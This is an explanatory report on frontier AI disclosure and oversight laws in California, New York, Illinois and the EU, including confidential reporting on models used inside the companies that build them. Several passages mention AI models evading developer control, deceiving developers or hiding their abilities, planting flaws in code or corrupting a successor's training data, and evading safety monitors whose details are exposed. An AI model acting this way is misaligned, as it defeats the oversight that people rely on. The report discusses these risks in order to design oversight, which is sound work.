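# Disclosure Requirements and Critical-Infrastructure Oversight for Frontier AI

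## What regulators cannot see, and when they could learn it

Disclosure requirements for frontier AI are laws that require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to tell the public or a government office what those models can do, what risks they carry and what has gone wrong with them. Critical-infrastructure oversight is an older body of law governing systems whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy, such as power grids, water works, banks and hospitals. Some governments now extend it to data centres. Both kinds of law have only recently been applied to AI. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, eight weeks later, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own.

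The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists information about frontier models that developers have and outsiders mostly lack: the training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. Leading companies also have in-house systems more capable than any they sell. Independent researchers cannot learn what developers know by training comparable models themselves, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

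In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that a company with money at stake should not be the only party that holds the evidence about its product. They use the example of tobacco companies, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Much of that research reached the public only through lawsuits, which ended in a settlement in 1998. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives, and note that many have published safety frameworks, which are written accounts of how they assess and limit severe risks.

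### Which models the laws cover

Legislators usually define a frontier model by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train it. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days of continuous work to reach it. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property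 damage, in a single incident of the kinds it lists, such as help with a biological weapon.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. A developer may contest this presumption, and the European Commission may also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

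A company can calculate a model's total training FLOP before the model exists, but it can't test the model's capabilities until afterward. However, any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would therefore take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. Bengio and colleagues add that developers now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions are still appropriate.

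### From the first chips to the first incident

What an official can do about a model depends largely on when the official learns of it. According to Barnett, a government can find a training run and, if it has the legal power, stop it, because training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. The finished model, however, runs on a handful of chips. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, take up about a terabyte for the largest open models. Anyone who holds them can copy them, and nobody can later prove that every copy is gone. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

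Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and writes to preserve the option of halting AI development altogether, and concedes that full monitoring of training may matter less to a government that only wants reports from companies. I̶t̶ 

matters for milder measures too, though, how early the news arrives. While a model sits on its developer's servers, an official can ask for another test, a delay or better security. Once strangers have downloaded it, there is nobody left to ask.

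The table shows the stages of one model's life cycle. These stages overlap in practice, since companies test throughout and staff often use a model while tests are still running.

| Stage | Who holds the information | Channel that could carry it | What a government could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or renting computing power | Chip sellers, data-centre owners, cloud firms, the developer | Know-your-customer rules, under which sellers identify their customers and report some of them | Ask about a training run before it starts |
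| Training | The developer; the cloud firm sees how much computation it uses | Notice to the European Commission that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP | Prepare tests, question the safeguards |
| Internal deployment | The developer alone | Confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Press for tighter control of staff use and of the weights |
| Testing | The developer and the evaluators it admits | Safety frameworks; test access for government experts | Ask for more tests or a delay, warn likely targets |
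| Release | The developer, then its users | Published release reports | Restrict a hosted service; do little about copied weights |
| Adoption by operators | Utilities, banks, hospitals; the developer only in part | Reports from operators to the regulators of their sectors | Limit particular uses, require a fallback |
| Incident | Whoever notices first | Incident reports, in California within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Contain the damage, warn others |

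Among the channels that now rest on a binding duty specific to large models, the EU's comes earliest. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will pass it. The Act's Recital 112, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, explains that training takes planning and a company has to allocate the computing power up front, so it knows in advance that it will pass the threshold. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts a large enough training run, but it need not tell anyone. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that SB 53 has no register of the companies it covers. At the US federal level, a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, had asked for reports on large training runs.

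Internal deployment is the hardest stage to see from outside. Kwon and Casper define it as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The system is doing real work, often with fewer safeguards than a public product and with access to the company's code. Internal use doesn't produce the user complaints, press coverage and outside research that follow a public release regardless of what the company discloses. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, whose sponsors must submit protocols and results before anything goes on sale. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use triggers no release report, however powerful it is.

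Anthropic first let its staff use an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), the public document on its abilities and risks, is dated 7 April, 42 days later. Developers send summaries of internal risk to Cal OES every three months by default, so a model could go from first staff use to public announcement between two summaries. Other models may stay internal for longer. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but the commercial reason they gave, a head start in research, is plausible.

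Mythos Preview is also the best example so far of what early notice can achieve. Anthropic gave selected partners access before release to look for security holes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as with the previous model. In the study's simulation of the release, a limited head start for defenders did better than either immediate release or an embargo, and cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The size of that reduction depends on the simulation's assumptions. Anthropic chose the partners, however, and software makers outside the programme had no right to the same warning.

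After a model's release, its developer, too, begins to lose track of how it is used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they publish, reports that IBM and Writer, which sell to other businesses, lack information from their customers about how much people use their models and for what purposes. A developer that publishes a model's weights may know almost nothing about its use. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest collecting usage figures from the firms that host models, which can count downloads and queries. When something goes wrong, the first to notice may be an operator or a victim with no duty to report it under a frontier AI law. The breach of the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 tested those reporting laws.

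### Public disclosure and confidential reporting

SB 53 requires both public disclosure and confidential reporting. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, with each new model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows and keep the full text for five years. They send their summaries of risk from internal use only to Cal OES. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need may read them.

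Bommasani and colleagues lean towards publication because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens often spot technological harms before an agency with few staff does. For commercially sensitive material, they accept disclosure to government instead, provided the government can keep it safe. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups information about internal models into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and its list is intended for both public documents and private reports. A confidential report can in principle contain more, but nobody outside the office that receives it can tell whether it was accurate or whether anyone acted on it. Kwon and Casper note that California asks for summaries rather than the underlying test data and cannot independently check them. That falls short of the "trust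 but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

### Three meanings of infrastructure oversight

People use "infrastructure oversight" to mean three different things. The first is oversight of the computing facilities on which AI runs, covering who owns the data centres, who rents the chips and how secure the buildings are. The second is oversight of AI suppliers as essential providers, in the way that some financial regulators supervise a critical third party, a supplier on which so many regulated firms depend that its failure would hurt them all at once. Bengio and colleagues explain that this is a concern because a small number of models underpin applications in health care, finance and education, and a fault in one can spread to everything built on it. The third is oversight of operators, meaning the utilities, banks and hospitals that use AI in their own systems.

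Different disclosures give regulators different information. From a complete register of data centres, a health regulator could learn who is able to train a frontier model, but not which hospitals rely on the same model. A water company can report that it uses AI to control its pumps without knowing how the model behaved in its developer's tests.

### The evidence dilemma, and the road to SB 53

Legislators have to choose among these channels before they know how large the danger is. Bommasani and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", a term they take from the first international scientific report on AI safety. Early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities jump. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence: public documents,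 access for outside researchers, and reports of harm. This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it. A reporting duty is itself an early measure that imposes a burden, though a modest one where companies already write the documents for their own use. An office that receives an alarming report also still needs the power to act on it.

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. It would have created a state board for frontier models, required safety protocols before training began, obliged developers to hire outside auditors, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and made operators of computing clusters check whether customers meant to train a covered model. Technology companies lobbied hard against it (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI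 safety bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed, however, that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Wiener replied in a statement from his office that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

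Newsom then asked three academic and policy leaders for advice, and their working group published the California Report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report and became law exactly one year after the veto. It kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP that Newsom had questioned but dropped the state board, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the customer checks. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that amendments removed the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Amendments also took risk assessments of models in internal use out of the public documents, and developers now send summaries of them to Cal OES in confidence. The committee called those summaries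 particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release.

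## Registration, safety frameworks and release reports

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model. New York and Illinois have copied both requirements and added registration, which California does not require. In the EU, developers send similar but fuller documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

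### California's two documents

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a framework must address. The most important is the developer's capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it would treat a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk. A framework must describe how the developer sets these thresholds and tests models against them, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The remaining topics are technical standards, outside assessors, security for unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, risks from internal use, and rules for updating the framework.

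Developers decide what to include under each heading. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that neither state mandates any particular test, so it is unclear how much testing a company must do to comply. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists the proper level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

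The law requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. This gives outsiders something to check, but it also rewards vague drafting, because it is much harder to show that a company failed to do "appropriate" testing than that it skipped a specific test it had promised before every release. Developers may also loosen their frameworks without anyone's approval, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. A company could therefore raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross and work under the new rule for a month before the public could read it.

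Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report that gives its website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card containing all this information meets the requirement. Developers must publish the report before or at release. Giving outsiders access to the model mainly for evaluation does not count as release. A "substantially modified" model also needs a new report, but the company explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

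These summaries cover catastrophic risks, which are defined narrowly. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or one of several listed crimes without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form. An AI system that shut down a power grid because it misread sensor data would probably fall outside the definition, regardless of how many people died.

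Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish the basic report and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for violating either requirement.

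### Registration in New York

Summaries of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act written before spring 2026 are unreliable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that repealed the original text and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. Gluck's January comparison lists court orders among the attorney general's remedies, but the remedies clause in the replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), provides only for money penalties.

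The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It uses the same thresholds and ten framework topics as California's law. A California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. Gluck thinks the change of verb may have no legal effect, or may modestly signal that the state expects developers to describe their actual practice. The words "in detail" give an official somewhat better grounds for rejecting a framework that is too general.

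Registration is New York's main addition. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and owners, and three contacts who must answer official inquiries. A privately held company must list everyone who holds 5 percent or more, or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only holders of 50 percent or more, and many such companies have none. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or the information in the statement changes materially. They also share the cost of the office that administers the law.

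That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January to file. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), a state spokesperson would not give specifics about the consequences of failing to register. Under the statute, DIGIT may charge such companies $1,000 a day after a hearing, plus any unpaid share of its costs. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, also counts a missing disclosure statement among the violations for which the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney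 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports.

The statute bans unregistered development, which resembles a licence requirement, but it lists no safety test that a company must pass and states no ground on which DIGIT may refuse a complete filing. DIGIT must publish a list of registered developers, which will name companies but not models. A company that trains six frontier models could file much the same form as a company that trains one.

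DIGIT prescribes the form of the statement and may write regulations that add reporting or publication duties, including a duty to send frameworks directly to the office. California's Cal OES has no comparable power. SB 53 lets it write regulations only on which federal incident-reporting rules it will accept in place of the state's, and only the legislature can change the definitions. New York could therefore correct a badly designed form within months, while California would need a new law. A further New York proposal, the "RAISE Act 2.0", would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could restrict developers' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

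### What Illinois adds

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as a close copy of the other two laws with one large addition, a requirement that an independent auditor check each large developer's compliance every year from 2028. The act sets requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. It also requires developers to renew their ownership disclosure every year, compared with every two years in New York.

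| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office in charge | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Safety framework | Ten topics | The same ten, "in detail" | Ten topics |
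| Report at release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

The three laws together work much like a national standard, since a developer that sells across the country is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state. OpenAI has endorsed this and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives a more political explanation for the laws' passage: the states' stricter proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did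 became law. If so, the laws' main effect on the leading developers is to make existing practices harder to abandon, while developers that had published little have more to change.

### The European filings

An EU developer first files a notice that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so the European register is organised by model, while New York's is organised by company.

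The later documents come from the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show compliance with the Act, while those that refuse, as Meta did, must show compliance another way. Signatories have four weeks after their notice to finalize a safety framework, and must then give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days. Before a model goes on the European market, they also prepare a model report for the office that covers the model's intended behaviour, the risks the company looked for, its test results and its safeguards.

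The model report must also justify the company's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. This may be the most useful passage in any of these documents, and American release reports have no equivalent. If a company writes that a model is safe to release because it can't complete a certain kind of cyberattack alone, officials know they should reopen the case if the model is later found to be able to. The public may see only a summary, or nothing if the company judges that publication would not help reduce the risk. The Act's fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

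### The complaints against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, used OpenAI's own publications to accuse the company of breaking SB 53, which had been in force for about a month. OpenAI's framework divides dangerous abilities into levels and sets safeguards for each. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, it said it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first model it had rated that way. The Midas Project argued that the framework then required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

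OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant those safeguards for models that combined high cyber ability with the capacity to act autonomously over long periods, and that its indirect tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that capacity. The company said it was confident that it complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September 2026 the Midas Project complained again that OpenAI had not followed its framework.

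In the February dispute, a small group with no inside access compared the model's rating with a rule in OpenAI's framework and found an apparent mismatch within days of the release. Outsiders could make that comparison only because OpenAI had published both documents. But the group could not test whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, and on OpenAI's reading the whole case depended on that. SB 53 also does not assign any agency to decide what an ambiguous framework means. The law excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. An attorney general could therefore argue that a company is responsible for its own unclear drafting, if a court agreed with the stricter reading. A company that expects that argument will probably write more exceptions into its next framework.

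### Evidence from the Toxics Release Inventory

AI disclosure is too recent to show whether publication makes companies safer. The best-studied comparison is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which required factories to report their releases of listed chemicals but did not limit them. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Under the original programme, a factory with at least ten full-time employees had to report every year if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or otherwise used more than 10,000 pounds. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published how much of each chemical each plant released into air, water and land.

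Between 1988 and 1998, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by about 45 percent. Investors seem to have been part of the reason. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries did.

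Researchers dispute how much of the fall was real. The law let factories estimate their releases instead of installing monitors. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compared companies' figures with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match what the monitors measured. Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) examined the reporting thresholds. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical to just below the threshold stops reporting and seems to have stopped polluting, though it may still release thousands of pounds. Bennear calculated that this could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so the real reduction cannot all be attributed to publication.

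Even on the sceptical figures, publication probably did some good, but the result is hard to apply to AI. A pound of benzene is the same at every plant, so journalists could rank factories and investors could compare this year with last. Frontier developers choose their own thresholds and tests, so one company's "High" need not match another's. There is also no annual total of catastrophic harm that could be seen to fall. The inventory's lesson about accuracy is easier to apply. Researchers found the errors because the EPA had its own monitors, and a state that receives only a developer's summary has nothing to compare it with.

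### Trade secrets, security and compelled speech

Developers object that detailed frameworks and test results would show rivals how they build and evaluate their models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address this by allowing redactions. The Toxics Release Inventory also lets a company withhold a chemical's name as a trade secret, but the company must justify the claim to the EPA and publish a generic name instead. Under SB 53, no agency has to approve a redaction, and Cal OES has no express right to see the full text that the developer keeps. That text might come to light only if the attorney general sued. Giving the state a confidential copy would protect trade secrets equally well and let an official judge whether the redacted material qualified.

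Security raises a harder problem, because a precise account of a model's safeguards can help someone get around them. A thief could also learn which weights to steal from a published finding that a model gives expert help with a pathogen. American law calls for summaries and permits redactions for cybersecurity, public safety and national security, so outsiders may be unable to check the most important passages. Europe gives the regulator the full text and the public a summary, which loses less information but makes the AI Office's files a target for theft.

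The compelled-speech objection is specific to the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, a test the Supreme Court set in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It held that these reports forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects.

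Defenders of the frontier laws can reply that a safety framework describes a company's own procedures in words it chooses, and that catastrophic risk concerns deaths and physical or financial damage, not the merits of anyone's lawful speech. That seems right for most of the ten topics. The argument is weaker for the risk assessment, because a statement that a model could help someone build a weapon is partly a prediction. Release dates and supported languages are legally safe to require, but regulators have little use for them. A legislature that wants more useful disclosures that are easier to defend in court could ask for facts about the tests, such as which ones the company ran, on which version of the model and with what scores, and let readers draw their own conclusions.

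### What reaches the regulator early

By early January 2027, New York should know which companies consider themselves large frontier developers, who owns the private ones and whom to contact. Officials can use safety frameworks before any particular model appears. The frameworks describe which abilities a company considers dangerous and what it has promised to do if it finds them, so an official can ask in advance whether an outside test mentioned in a framework has been arranged. A release report has much better information about the model itself, but a company may publish it at the same time as the model, which would leave officials no time to ask for another test before the public gets access.

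Some developers will not appear in New York's or Illinois's registers. Since revenue decides who counts as "large", a start-up could raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model without needing a framework or a registration until its revenue passed the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes that a definition can be so broad that it burdens fairly harmless models or so narrow that it misses dangerous ones. Companies also decide for themselves whether they meet the definition. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology should aim for definitions that others can verify, but outsiders can at present only estimate how much computation went into a model.

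When a company does register, the public documents that the three states require do not have to list its models in training, the computing power they use, the raw test results or its customers. Release reports describe a model's intended uses in general terms, so a power regulator could not tell from them whether any utility was using the model.

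## Confidential reports on models used inside the company

Employees usually work with a model before customers do, and some models never reach customers. Reports issued at release therefore come after internal use has begun, and they don't cover models that are never released. California has required confidential summaries of the risks from internal use since January 2026, and New York will require them from 2027.

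### Why internal use gives the earliest evidence

Some models that companies use in research are "helpful-only" versions, which Kwon and Casper describe as complying with any request. Employees may also rewrite a model's standing instructions and let it start training runs or direct other AI systems. Tests of the public product can therefore understate what a model with the same weights does inside the company.

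AI research is the most important internal use because it affects every later model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in late 2025 that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code. OpenAI's Sam Altman set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised research model could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data. The flaw might then reach customers in a later product, even if they didn't know the model that caused it existed.

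Internal use also shows how fast a company is progressing. Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used Mythos Preview. Such a figure depends on how staff judge their own work, but officials who saw it rise from one quarter to the next would have an earlier warning than any release report could give.

### What California receives

Under the text that the California Legislature enacted, the internal-use section of a developer's safety framework must cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer then carries out the assessments its framework promises. Every three months, it sends Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of this kind, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. Cal OES does not have to approve that schedule.

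Developers submit the summaries through a secure portal. The Cal OES web page that links to it, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the statute's wording and does not list what a summary must contain. The statute does prescribe four items for incident reports, including whether the incident involved internal use. The phrase "any assessment" also has an awkward effect, since a company that often tests its internal models has more to send than one that rarely does.

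Cal OES staff with access to these confidential summaries have no duty to review them, although SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports. The yearly report that the office must send the legislature and governor from January 2027 covers only incidents. The clause on sharing reports with other agencies and the federal government mentions incident reports and employees' reports, but not the summaries. Kwon and Casper read that clause as covering reports generally, which the wording doesn't seem to support. An alarming summary could therefore legally go no further than Cal OES.

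SB 53's penalties cover failing to send a compliant summary, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to these documents. But it is hard to tell whether a summary complies if nobody has prescribed what it must contain.

New York's duty is almost identical. *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an article from the insurance publisher IRMI, quotes the same three-month default and a provision allowing another reasonable schedule. The summaries will go to DIGIT, which could use its rule-making power to require a template. Cal OES lacks that power, so it could offer a similar form through its portal but probably could not make companies fill it in.

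### How far EU rules reach

The EU AI Act ties its duties for general-purpose models to "placing on the market", and it is unclear whether a model that only employees use meets that condition. Kwon and Casper point to the Act's Recital 97, under which a developer that builds its own model into an AI system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Staff normally connect an internal model to tools and company code, which makes it part of a system, so Kwon and Casper conclude that most working internal models would be covered.

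That conclusion is open to challenge. The same recital exempts models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exemption for a model used as a research assistant, but the Commission could answer that a model that writes the training code for the next product is essential to that product. The conclusion also assumes that the internal use takes place in the EU, while most frontier developers do their research elsewhere. A separate exemption covers systems built solely for scientific research, though Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial development should not qualify. The dispute has gained practical importance since the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

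Even where the Act does apply, the AI Office learns little about an internal model's abilities. It may receive the notice that training has passed 10^25 FLOP, the developer's general safety framework, and reports of serious incidents at any point in the model's life. The detailed model report is not due until the model is about to go on the market. It must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build and evaluate other models, so officials may learn about months of internal use only afterward. California receives less detailed information, but can receive it while the model is still in-house.

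### What the laws leave open

Both American laws require a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. Suppose twenty researchers try a model for a week, and two months later 2,000 engineers rely on it every day. The use became extensive at some point, but Kwon and Casper point out that the statutes don't specify whether to measure duration, volume, or how much the company depends on the results.

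Internal models also change between reports. A product needs stable versions because customers build on it, but a company can retrain an internal model every day and split it into several variants. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March its abilities may be quite different, though no single change seemed large enough to report. The EU's code handles this somewhat better. A developer may have to update its report when a model gets new tools or more computing power at the time of use, but the developer still decides whether a change was material.

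The most important finding is that officials must know whom to ask, and what to ask about, before they can request information. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights on request. But the government could not demand the facts that would show a company is covered, such as how much computation it used and what its model can do, until it had shown that the company is covered. New York's register of companies solves half of this problem, since an official there would know which company to write to but not what to ask about.

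Kwon and Casper describe two ways to define when duties begin. A legislature could look at what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or lets it reach sensitive infrastructure. This fits the risk well but depends on the company's own account. It could also set a threshold for the total computation spent running a model in-house, which is easier to verify but may catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. If the two were combined, a company that crossed the threshold would have to tell the regulator that the model exists, and what the model does would determine how much the company had to report about it.

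### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues, who discuss what a report should contain, include any model that does sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research or safety testing, even if customers can also buy it. This scope is broader than Kwon and Casper's definition and closer to SB 53, whose summaries cover internal use of all a company's frontier models. It is also more sensible, because a model on public sale can damage a training run as easily as a secret one.

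On **capabilities**, Charnock and colleagues would have a developer explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, where their abilities differ, how the internal models score on a few tests of research skill, and what share of internal computing they use. This would reveal sudden jumps in ability. If an internal model is a variant of a public one, officials can also infer what safety training it probably had. The disclosures carry a commercial risk, because a rival could learn of a new training run long before release, or see computing power shift towards automated research and speed up its own research. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay, with rounded or relative figures for computing.

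Information on **usage** covers the tasks a model performs, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of its changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. An official can use it to judge how far an error could spread. It also exposes how a company organises its research, so the public version could be limited to broad categories of work. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality cannot protect a company from a regulator who dislikes what it reads, though a reporting law need not offer that protection.

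**Safety mitigations** are harder to disclose safely. Outside scrutiny helps. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. But an exact description of a monitor would help a thief or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate the methods that shape a model's behaviour, which are mostly safe to publish, from the systems that catch violations. They would share details of those systems only with trusted readers, through encrypted channels like those auditors already use.

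The last category, **governance**, covers forbidden uses, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying model behavior. Anthropic, for instance, held a 24-hour alignment testing period before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before broader internal use of its model Astra. A periodic report could state whether the company followed such a rule and what the tests found. A company facing disclosure may examine itself less closely to avoid having bad news to report. It might also cite a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own.

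If companies will not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards are in place, and how much of the work on the training pipeline is reviewed by human experts. They want a report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Requiring a report after significant changes means that a model that enters use just after a quarterly report would be covered without waiting for the next one.

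### A model quarterly report

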